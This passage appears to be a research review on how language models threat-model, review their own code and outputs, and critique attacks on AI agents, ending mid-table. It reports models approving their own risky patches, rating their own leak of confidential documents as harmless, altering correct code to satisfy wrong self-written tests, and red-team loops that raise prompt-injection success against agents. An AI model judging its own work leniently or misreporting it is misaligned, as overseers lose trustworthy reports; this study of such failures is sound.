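In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code of seven sample applications and write threats in a fixed form that names the attacker, their access, the action and the harm. In one example, an insider with permission to read a chatbot's database copies private conversations out of it. The model then expanded the threats into attack trees with AND and OR nodes, and separate software matched each step to the ATT&CK technique with the most similar description. The run produced 84 threats and 100 trees.

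Three AI raters graded every item, and a fourth could confirm or lower their grades. On a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, the threats averaged 0.63 and the trees 0.64. The most common defects in the threats were overstated claims and references to components the application did not have. The ATT&CK matches did far worse, with only 29% judged defensible.

Leo and colleagues also asked the same model to do the whole job in a single call, naming the ATT&CK techniques itself. The raters then accepted 63% of the matches. The threats also scored higher, at 0.71, and the cost was about a sixth as much. The trees scored slightly lower, at 0.59, and had 87 steps per application instead of 240, so the main benefit of splitting up the work was broader coverage.

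All of these grades depend on AI raters from the same family as the model that wrote the trees. A judge from a different family regraded a sample of 56 items. It came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of the ratings, which is a loose test on a five-grade scale, and gave the same grade about half the time. When the two differed, the judge was usually more generous. The procedure includes a review by human experts, but Leo and colleagues report no scores from it.

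Nobody established that the trees are valid. Ordinary programs check that each step has a proper place in the tree and that references point to something that exists. They cannot determine whether the steps under an AND node are enough to reach the goal, or whether one of them is unnecessary. The AI raters graded the logic of the attack paths as only one of several qualities. A stricter test would be to write out the set of attacks each tree allows, as Mauw and Oostdijk's definition permits, and have an expert check each one.

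The system also builds each tree separately. If one stolen account makes two attacks possible, the account appears in two trees, and a defender could overlook that a single measure would stop both.

Other studies cover related tasks. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) qualitatively compares attack graphs (maps of an attacker's possible routes) that models and human experts drew for the same security exercises. For one exercise, the expert's graph had nine nodes, Claude Sonnet 4's had eight, and GPT-4o's had four and lacked key details. *STAF* (2025) describes a system that turns attack trees for car software into tests that a computer can run. These tests would help confirm whether an attack works, but the system needs a finished tree to start from.

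### What the studies leave untested

The table sets the three kinds of study against the criteria that threat modelling and attack trees suggest.

| Criterion | Labelling threats | Listing threats | Building trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies the opponent | The question supplies the threat | Not scored | Required by the format, not scored separately |
| Finds most of the threats | Tested for labels only | Tested against experts' lists or a tutorial | Graded by AI raters |
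| Avoids false threats | Tested for labels only | Not tested | Graded by AI raters |
| Breaks goals down validly | Not part of the task | Not part of the task | Programs check the format, AI raters grade the logic |
| Ranks attacks for that opponent | Not part of the task | A formula does it | A formula does it |
| Shows that the attack works | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The systems that rank attacks do so by calculation rather than with the language model. *ThreatCompute* uses a formula based on known vulnerabilities to estimate how many days an attacker of a given skill would need to compromise each component. For an attacker of intermediate skill, the quickest route to destroying data in Kubernetes Goat would take an estimated 4.2 days. The software checks that each step fits the system's structure, but Wimbauer and colleagues did not carry out the attacks. *ThreatForest*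 calculates the probability that an attacker reaches each step, partly from the similarity scores behind its ATT&CK matches, and the raters rejected most of those matches. Neither study tests whether a model would change its ranking when the opponent or the defences change.

Direct comparisons between models and people are also scarce. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy cite a 2024 study in which Sędkowski had three models identify threats from network scans and concluded that they did about as well as humans. None of the larger studies gives people and models the same system designs and scores their answers by the same rules.

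Most of the large models in these studies date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. There appear to be no published results on these tasks for the leading models of late 2026. The scores probably understate what current models can do, perhaps by a lot, but testing newer models would not make up for the missing false-alarm counts or the untested attacks.

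None of the studies had a model carry out threat modelling on a system it had designed itself. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want to use language models to analyse other people's applications that contain language models. They have run only one trial so far, and did not score the result. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a vague request, and it replied with questions about which part of the system to analyse and which catalogue of threats to follow.

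Munshi and colleagues had most of what they needed to test whether a model overlooks more threats in a design it helped create than in one it sees for the first time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped create their 100 designs, which engineers reviewed and corrected. Munshi and colleagues left the model out of the comparison because its involvement might have biased the results, so they didn't measure that bias.

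## Do models judge their own work more leniently?

Munshi and colleagues were right to worry that a model might favour designs it had helped create. In most of the recent experiments, at least some models judge their own work more leniently than they judge the same work in another setting, or than other models judge it. The size of the effect varies a lot with the model, the task and how the question is presented.

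A reviewer who approves everything is lenient, but a reviewer can also be inaccurate without being lenient, for example by deciding on a coin toss. Early research didn't separate leniency from inaccuracy because it mostly measured whether a model's answers improved after it had reviewed them.

### Early hopes, and what has changed

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a loop in which one model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, using three prompts and no extra training. On one constrained writing task, the loop raised the score from 44% to 67%.

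Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that much of this early success came from how researchers set up the tests. When Huang's team wrote clearer instructions for the same writing task, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and the loop lowered the score to 75.1%. Other studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

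The reason is easy to see in symbols. If a model starts with accuracy a, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones, review helps only when

(1 − a) × f > a × b.

GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy, so making just 5% of its right answers wrong would outweigh fixing every wrong one. The models abandoned many correct answers, so they weren't being lenient here. Huang and colleagues say the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

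Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and often correct themselves as they go. Some newer results on models reviewing their own work are also better. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method where a model writes its reasoning as separate steps, looks for the faulty one and starts again from the last good step. This method produced a net gain in correct answers without outside help, although older methods could still introduce more wrong answers than they corrected.

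In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems without running any code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 programs and broke 6, which raised the share of correct programs from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 3 of its own programs and broke 3, so its score stayed at 91.4%.

The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule. It is less clear how much reasoning training contributed to the change. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models that revise an answer after their usual reasoning, but notes that including them doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

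### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in two positions. Suppose a user asks for 1 + 1. In one version, the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply.

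The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's reply) / P(right | error in the user's message).

A value of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. If it never recovers from the same error in the user's message either, Tsui sets the value to 0. On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

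The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The tests ranged from trivial sums to harder problems containing mistakes from real model-written solutions. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often already capable of correcting it. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did better with errors in their own replies than with errors elsewhere.

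However, Tsui does not ask the model to judge the answer. A model usually stops after writing a complete answer, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of who appears to have written the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The blind spot therefore measures whether a model starts to correct an error unprompted, which is not quite the same as whether it would approve the error if asked.

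The errors were also inserted artificially. When Tsui put real mistakes by small models in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. As Tsui also points out, the 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

### Asking for a verdict

Khullar and colleagues did ask for verdicts. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on four datasets:

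- **Code correctness.** The model writes a patch for a real software bug and rates its correctness. The project's tests show whether the patch works.
- **Code risk.** Comments planted in the code tell the model to write something insecure. The researchers kept only the patches in which it complied, then asked how risky each was and whether to approve it.
- **Computer use.** The model rates the risk of actions in 200 prepared situations, many of which involve scam emails.
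- **Confidential email.** The model works as an email assistant under threat of replacement, can leak secret documents, and rates the risk of what it did.

They compared up to three arrangements. In the fresh context, the patch or action appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appears as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

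The measure for code correctness is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% in a fresh context to 8% and 11% in the other two conditions. Ratings rose most for failing patches, where leniency does the most harm.

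In one code-risk setting, the models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when the conversation presented the patch as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

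Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings stayed within about half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias a judge, so the effect may depend on the task or the wording.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, the bias weakened only in some cases, perhaps because the longer reasoning made the code seem less like something the model had just written.

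The bias was strongest for work the model had produced itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who tested a reviewer only on another model's patches would therefore miss the problem. However, the prepared computer-use situations also produced large shifts. Results on prepared essays were mixed, and seven of the ten models were on average harsher towards essays presented as their own.

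Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple conversations, not long sessions in which an agent may have made hundreds of decisions and had its early work replaced by a summary.

### Leniency without a shared conversation

Khullar and colleagues measured how ratings changed when the same work moved from a fresh context into the model's own conversation. If a model also favours its own work in the fresh context, their comparison doesn't measure that part of the bias. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models, and it can occur even when the judge doesn't know who wrote them.

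Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be the better one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, therefore compares how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the models' names did not help. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

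Another difficulty is that a model which gets a hard question wrong will probably misjudge other answers to it too, so its confusion can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing the judge's preference for its own wrong answer with a fairer baseline, its preference for a similar wrong answer from an equally capable model.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on code. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each reviewed 2,180 implementations that the ten had written for real software projects. Half were wrong, and each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers worked in a fresh environment with the identity of the model that wrote the code removed, and they could write and run tests.

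All three GPT models were much more lenient toward their own code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of the other models' wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference, but most of those accepted nearly everything, so they could hardly have been more lenient toward their own code.

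The GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, 14% to 34% compared with 45% to 61% of the others'. They accepted more of their own code whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects almost cancel out, so they were about equally poor at telling correct code from incorrect code in their own work and in the others'. Across all authors, the best reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs.

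The tests were very different, which may explain why this seems to conflict with GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99. Khullar and colleagues compared working and failing patches for different bugs, so a model could do well partly by recognising which bugs were hard. Cuadron and Gupta compared two versions of the same change. Their wrong versions also came from agents that had tested the work and declared it finished, so most of the easily noticed mistakes were already gone.

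### What could cause the leniency?

Models may fail to start correcting themselves because they rarely see examples of self-correction in training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data. In five common datasets for ordinary models, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%, which is strong evidence that training data causes much of this failure. The shortage of such examples doesn't explain why models rate their own work leniently, because Khullar and colleagues found that bias in reasoning models too.

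Another possible explanation is that a model tends to find its own text predictable and may mistake predictable text for good text. This would explain why hiding the author's name has so little effect and why models favour the outputs of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the idea using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. The study compared outputs that were equally unsurprising to the judge, and scored self-preference so that anything above 1 means bias. The score was still 1.48 for programming problems, though only 1.03 for medical ones, so predictability does not fully explain the bias, at least for code. Bias was clearly greater when the judge could tell that an output was its own, with a score of 1.88 for programming.

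Familiarity also can't explain why GPT-5 rated the same patch differently in different positions, since the patch was equally familiar in both. Commitment, the idea that a model stays consistent with a step it has just taken, fits that result better. But if a patch's position in the conversation were enough, Claude Sonnet 4 should have judged GPT-5's patches more leniently when they appeared as its own work, and it did not. Most likely, familiarity and commitment combine, so the bias is strongest when the work appears in the model's own reply and also looks like something it would write.

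Tsui's results seem to contradict this, because errors that the models had not written still caused a large blind spot when placed in their replies. The results probably differ because Tsui let the model continue its reply, while Khullar and colleagues asked it for a rating. Asking for a rating may prompt the model to check the text, somewhat as the word "Wait" does. A model can fail to correct an inserted error as it continues and still judge the error correctly when asked. If so, placing text in a model's reply is enough to stop the model from checking it, but the model's rating is usually biased only if it really produced the work.

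Experiments on a model's internal activity give some direct evidence that the position of an error affects whether the model corrects it. Tsui computed the average difference in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity between errors in a user's message and the same errors in the model's own reply, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's message. The model's rate of recovery from errors in its own replies to school maths problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. The word "Wait" barely changed the activity in that direction, so it must work through a different mechanism.

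None of this explains the GPT models' reviews in a fresh environment, where they had no earlier step to defend. A reviewer may be comparing the code with the solution it would have written. It would then repeat its own misreading of a request and approve the result, but object to another model's correct solution because it looks different. This would explain why the GPT models tended to accept their own code and reject other models' code, whether or not the code was correct. Cuadron and Gupta did not test this directly, but the results of the reviewers' own tests are consistent with it. Reviewers ran tests in almost every review, but no reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in more than 13% of pairs.

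### What a fresh session or a different model adds

A fresh session removes whatever bias comes from the conversation. For GPT-5's patches, it raised the AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.99. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the fresh session, Claude raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer of the errors.

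A second review in the same session did worse, with an F1 of 21.7%, and the gap between it and the fresh session was statistically significant. Also giving the fresh reviewer the original request didn't help (F1 was 23.8%). A second review is therefore probably better done in a new session. The evidence is weak, though, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and Song had to discard one batch of results of uncertain origin. Using planted errors may also understate the value of a fresh session, since the model didn't make those errors itself.

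A different model might have different gaps in its knowledge. Xiang and colleagues measured the share of correct programs for every pairing of writer and reviewer:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5's programs improved slightly more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude wrote better programs to begin with, so these results may reflect the reviewer's ability more than its independence. A reviewer from another company can break more programs than it fixes if it is the weaker programmer and is free to rewrite the work.

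*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared combinations of reviews on the same 30 pieces. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less than two reviews by the same model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

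Reliable outside information helps more than starting a new session. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last. Without feedback, the agents later fixed 8% to 30% of the tests they had broken. When told only that verification had failed, but not where or why, they fixed 28% to 60%. Restarting the agent on the same code without that message did not help.

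## Do models find the security holes in code they wrote?

Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers were looking for functional mistakes, which ordinary use may eventually reveal. A security hole can stay hidden for years because the program works normally unless someone tries to make it fail. But code has an advantage over essays and threat models as a test of adversarial reasoning, since an exploit or a mathematical proof can settle whether a suspected hole is real.

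Models often leave security holes in the code they write for security-sensitive tasks. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, tested six recent open-weight reasoning models on two sets of such tasks. Between 13% and 36% of the working programs failed the security tests in one set, and 43% to 61% failed in the other. Results look better for everyday code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares changes that five coding agents and human programmers made to real projects, and finds no type of vulnerability that is more common overall in the agents' code than in the human code. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the human ones, although they appeared in 3.3% of Claude Code's changes.

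### Proving that a flaw is real

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 programming requests each. The requests were ordinary ones, such as a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. All seven models produced lines like this one:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. The danger is that a 32-bit number cannot exceed 2^32 − 1, and a larger result wraps around to zero and starts again. Blain and Noiseux's software searches for suspicious lines and turns the danger into a question for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Here the question is whether any n satisfies

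4n mod 2^32 < n.

Z3 finds that n = 2^30 + 1 makes the program reserve too little memory. Then 4n = 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program reserves 4 bytes but writes more than a billion integers, overwriting whatever is stored next to those bytes. A safe version would check the size of n first.

The software flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 proved a flaw in 1,055 programs, or 30% of the total, and the other flags came from pattern matching alone.

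The proof shows only that a dangerous value of n exists under 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine, C normally does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and the same n causes no overflow. Z3 also doesn't check whether an attacker could choose n, which depends on the rest of the system. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven of the flaws they had found and succeeded with six.

### Asking the author to look again

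For the self-review, Blain and Noiseux used an earlier, smaller collection of programs, which five models had written in response to 50 requests each. The Z3 solver had proved flaws in 90 of them. Blain and Noiseux gave each flawed program back to the model that wrote it and asked for a security review. One review failed for technical reasons, and the models recognised 70 of the other 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable.

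| Model | Recognised as vulnerable | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 67% |

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from about 69% to 86%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

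More seriously, the experiment had no safe programs as a control. A reviewer that called every program vulnerable would score 100%, so Mistral Large may be an excellent reviewer or may just flag everything. There is some reason to suspect that models in general report too many vulnerabilities. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked Claude Code to review nine short scripts by other models and list at most five vulnerabilities in each. It listed 45, the maximum, and counted unused code among them. The scripts may well have had that many problems, but nobody checked the findings independently.

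Blain and Noiseux also don't describe checking whether a review named the flaw that Z3 had proved. A model that missed the overflow but complained about something else may have counted as correct. The 78.7% therefore measures whether models can tell that code is vulnerable, but perhaps not whether they can identify the flaw.

### What the detection rate would mean in use

Suppose a company asks a model to review 1,000 functions, 300 of which are vulnerable. Assume that the model mistakenly flags 20% of the safe ones and that the 78.7% detection rate holds for every kind of security hole. Only the detection rate comes from the experiment.

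| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 vulnerable functions | 236 | 64 |
| 700 safe functions | 140 | 560 |

The company gets 376 warnings, of which 63% are right. About 10% of the 624 functions with no warning are vulnerable. That is lower than the 30% it started with, but still too high to skip further checks on anything important.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 50 of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the model would find 39 of them and raise 190 false alarms, so only 17% of its warnings would be right. The 20% false-alarm rate is a guess, but it falls within the range of rates at which the GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's study rejected their own correct programs.

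### Why write a flaw you can recognise?

Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have knowledge of these flaws but fail to use it when writing code. They contrast the 78.7% of vulnerable programs that models recognised in review with the 55.8% of all programs that were vulnerable when written. This comparison is not useful, because the two figures are shares of different things and come from different collections. The better evidence is that the models had written all 89 flawed programs themselves and then called most of them vulnerable.

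A simpler explanation is that the review request mentioned security and the original request didn't. Blain and Noiseux partly tested this by repeating the 50 requests with instructions to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of flagged programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory flaws hardly changed, so a reminder was not enough for these models. But nobody asked the models to review the code without mentioning security, so it remains unclear how many of the 70 detections came from the wording of the request.

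Newer reasoning models respond much better to a reminder. Han and colleagues told two of them that their code would run under strict security requirements, and to re-read their drafts and fix any weaknesses. On tasks where the models had previously written insecure code, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose from 13% to 62% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 7% to 59% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Choosing tasks that the models had already failed probably exaggerates the improvement a little, but the improvement is far too large for this choice to explain most of it.

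The remaining failures are the best evidence that models can identify a risk without preventing it. Han and colleagues read the reasoning behind all 187 insecure programs that the two models wrote despite the reminder. In 72% of them, the model had named the risk and still delivered insecure code. Sometimes it reasoned that protection was someone else's responsibility or that the user hadn't asked for it. In other cases it fixed only part of the problem, for example by blocking requests to private network addresses but still following redirects, which can lead to those same addresses. In the other 28%, the model considered unrelated risks and missed the real one.

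One run without the reminder shows how a model can fail to apply a point from earlier in its own reasoning. Qwen was writing a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and some text from the user. Early in its reasoning, it noted that two particular characters would make the text invalid. Its code checked for slashes and empty text but not for those characters, and when it reviewed the draft, it concluded that the check was sufficient. Han and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its output, so such accounts are only suggestive.

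The gap makes sense if avoiding a flaw is harder than recognising it. A reviewer can reject a program after finding one flaw, while the writer has to think of the danger at the right line, block every way to trigger it, and still deliver what the user asked for.

### Warning itself in advance

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models write safer code if they first list what could go wrong. Each of eight models named five likely weaknesses before writing each program, and the study used outside tools only to measure the result. On average, the share of programs with the weakness that the task was designed to provoke fell by just 1.9 percentage points.

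The results behind the average vary widely by model and benchmark. GPT-4o's rate fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on one benchmark and from 25.6% to 13.2% on another. On the second benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3%. Most of that increase came from tasks where its list didn't include the relevant weakness, so warning a model about the wrong weaknesses can be worse than giving it no warning.

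Yan and colleagues measured vulnerabilities with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns but misses many vulnerabilities. It flagged none of the 90 programs that Z3 had proved vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier test on code written by GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of programs and manual inspection found it in 74%. Yan and colleagues also didn't test whether the programs that looked safer still worked.

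They then gave the models CodeQL's findings and asked them to repair the code. The rate of the targeted weakness fell by 1.7, 4.7 and 5.5 points on the three benchmarks. When each model first explained the findings to itself, the rate fell by 1.6, 2.0 and 4.9 points. The reductions came from the tool's report, and the models' own explanations added nothing on average.

### Writing the tests before the code

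A model that tests its own program may write tests that suit the program. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, avoid this by having the model write the tests before the program. Their system looks up the five most relevant entries in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, and another model chooses among them. The model under test writes a functional test and a security test, then writes the program without seeing either. If the program fails, the model gets the error message and up to two attempts to repair the program. The system keeps a repair only if the program now passes a test it had failed and still passes those it had passed.

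For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of programs that were both working and secure, according to a separate set of tests, was:

- 81.2% with a plain request
- 87.9% with a coder and a reviewer that approved or rejected the code by judgement alone
- 89.4% with the catalogue entries, before any repairs
- 92.1% with the catalogue entries and test-guided repairs

About three quarters of the system's gain came before it ran any tests. The catalogue supplied the outside knowledge, and the model had to apply it. The reviewer's result shows that a model's own judgement can also help, although some of the reviewer's gain came from fixing programs that didn't work.

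Test-guided repair also mostly helped programs that had failed the functional tests. Across five models and 2,975 programs, it made 71 more programs both working and secure, and 66 of these had originally failed those tests. The models wrote the tests used for repair themselves, so the results still depended on their judgement. Eleven programs got worse, mostly because the models' tests were wrong. In one case, a test required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which the standard command doesn't do. The program was correct, but the model changed it to add a fake entry to the list.

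### Scanning while the model writes

Reasoning models usually draft their code well before they deliver it. Han and colleagues' system scans the draft as the model writes, checking each completed statement against security rules and checking larger blocks for flaws that span several lines. When a rule matches, the system pauses the model and inserts a warning that names the weakness, quotes the code and suggests a fix. The model then continues.

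The table gives the share of programs that were both secure and working, on the tasks where the models had previously written insecure code.

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Reminder to check for security | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Scanning with standard public rules | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| Scanning with rules made for these tasks | 80.5% | 88.3% |

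The strong result in the bottom row depends on rules that another model derived from insecure programs written for the same tasks. When Han and colleagues derived rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the insecure programs in that half and 7% in the other half. In ordinary use, the results would probably be much closer to those with the public rules, which were worse than the results from reminding the model to check its own work.

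The warnings also suggested a fix, and without it the success rate fell by 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma. Timing mattered less. Giving the same warnings after the model had finished produced a success rate within six points of that from scanning during the draft, although it used more computation. Most of the gain over the reminder therefore came from accurate outside information.

The models contributed some judgement of their own. The scanner raised 70 warnings about drafts of programs that turned out secure, and 45 of those drafts contained a real flaw that the model later fixed without help. When Han and colleagues deliberately triggered false warnings, the models explicitly rejected 45% of them.

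### How do frontier models do?

Al Mamun and Uddin also tested Claude Code, a full coding agent, running the frontier model Sonnet 5.5. It wrote programs for 48 tasks and could run and check them. When they asked it to make sure the code worked, 87.1% of its programs were secure. For six tasks, none of its five sessions produced a program that was both working and secure. When they also asked for security, the share of secure programs rose to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both working and secure barely changed, from 86.7% to 87.9%. These tasks were single functions, and larger projects give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

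The best recent evidence on diagnosis comes from code that the models had not written. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight frontier models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, with Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 statistically tied at the top. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

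In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but given a different explanation. A looser test would have counted many of those as successes, which is a reason to read Blain and Noiseux's 78.7% cautiously. Yang and colleagues also showed the models repaired versions of the changes, and the grader never credited a model with finding the original flaw in them. This result tests the grading more than it measures false alarms, because the researchers didn't verify the other problems the models reported.

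Reviewing its own code could be harder for a model than this, because the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. *The End of Code Review* (2026) concedes this risk while arguing for replacing human reviewers with agents. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) doubts that any number of AI reviewers can make generated code secure, because serious holes often appear only under rare combinations of conditions that a search can miss. Livshits would rather enforce strict rules as the code is written, such as a bounds check on every array access. That should work well for flaws like the memory overflow, where a rule can state what safe code looks like. It would do less for the file service's missing ownership check, because no general rule specifies which customers may read which files.

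## Will a model turn its criticism of itself into an attack?

A code reviewer can stop after explaining a flaw, but proving that the flaw matters requires turning the explanation into a working attack. Kang and colleagues studied this step with AI agents as the targets. The agents were good at explaining why an attack on them had failed, but most were much worse at writing a better one.

### Three ways to divide the work

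Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, ran the attacks in working imitations of more than 50 workplace environments, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. They paired each attack task with a harmful goal. A program inspects the simulated service afterwards, so an attack on a payment system counts only if the money has moved. When they told agents directly to carry out the harmful goals, almost all refused.

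Kang and colleagues used tasks from four of the platform's domains: telecom services, office workflows, customer records and code. Some attacks were direct, coming from the agent's user, and others were indirect, planted in something the agent read.

After each failed attack, a critic diagnoses the failure and a proposer writes the next attempt, which starts from a reset task. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

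Either job can go to the session that has just been attacked or to a separate one. Kang and colleagues compared three arrangements, using the same underlying model for every role within each comparison. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Diagnosis | Next attack | Direct | Indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
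| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

They did not test the fourth combination, in which a separate critic diagnoses the failure and the target writes the attack. That test would have shown whether the target also writes weak attacks when it works from the critic's diagnosis.

### Why the target's diagnosis helps

Moving the diagnosis into the target's session raised the overall success rate by 5.9 points. Kang and colleagues argue that a separate critic has only the information the software passes to it. An agent may give the same harmless reply whether it rejected a planted instruction or never encountered one, but the attacker needs to respond differently in each case. The target's session still contains the instructions, the tool results and, in some systems, the target's written reasoning.

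To test whether the reasoning matters, researchers removed it but kept the rest of the session's history. A separate attacker then worked from the resulting diagnosis.

| Target | Attack | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct | 42% | 25% |
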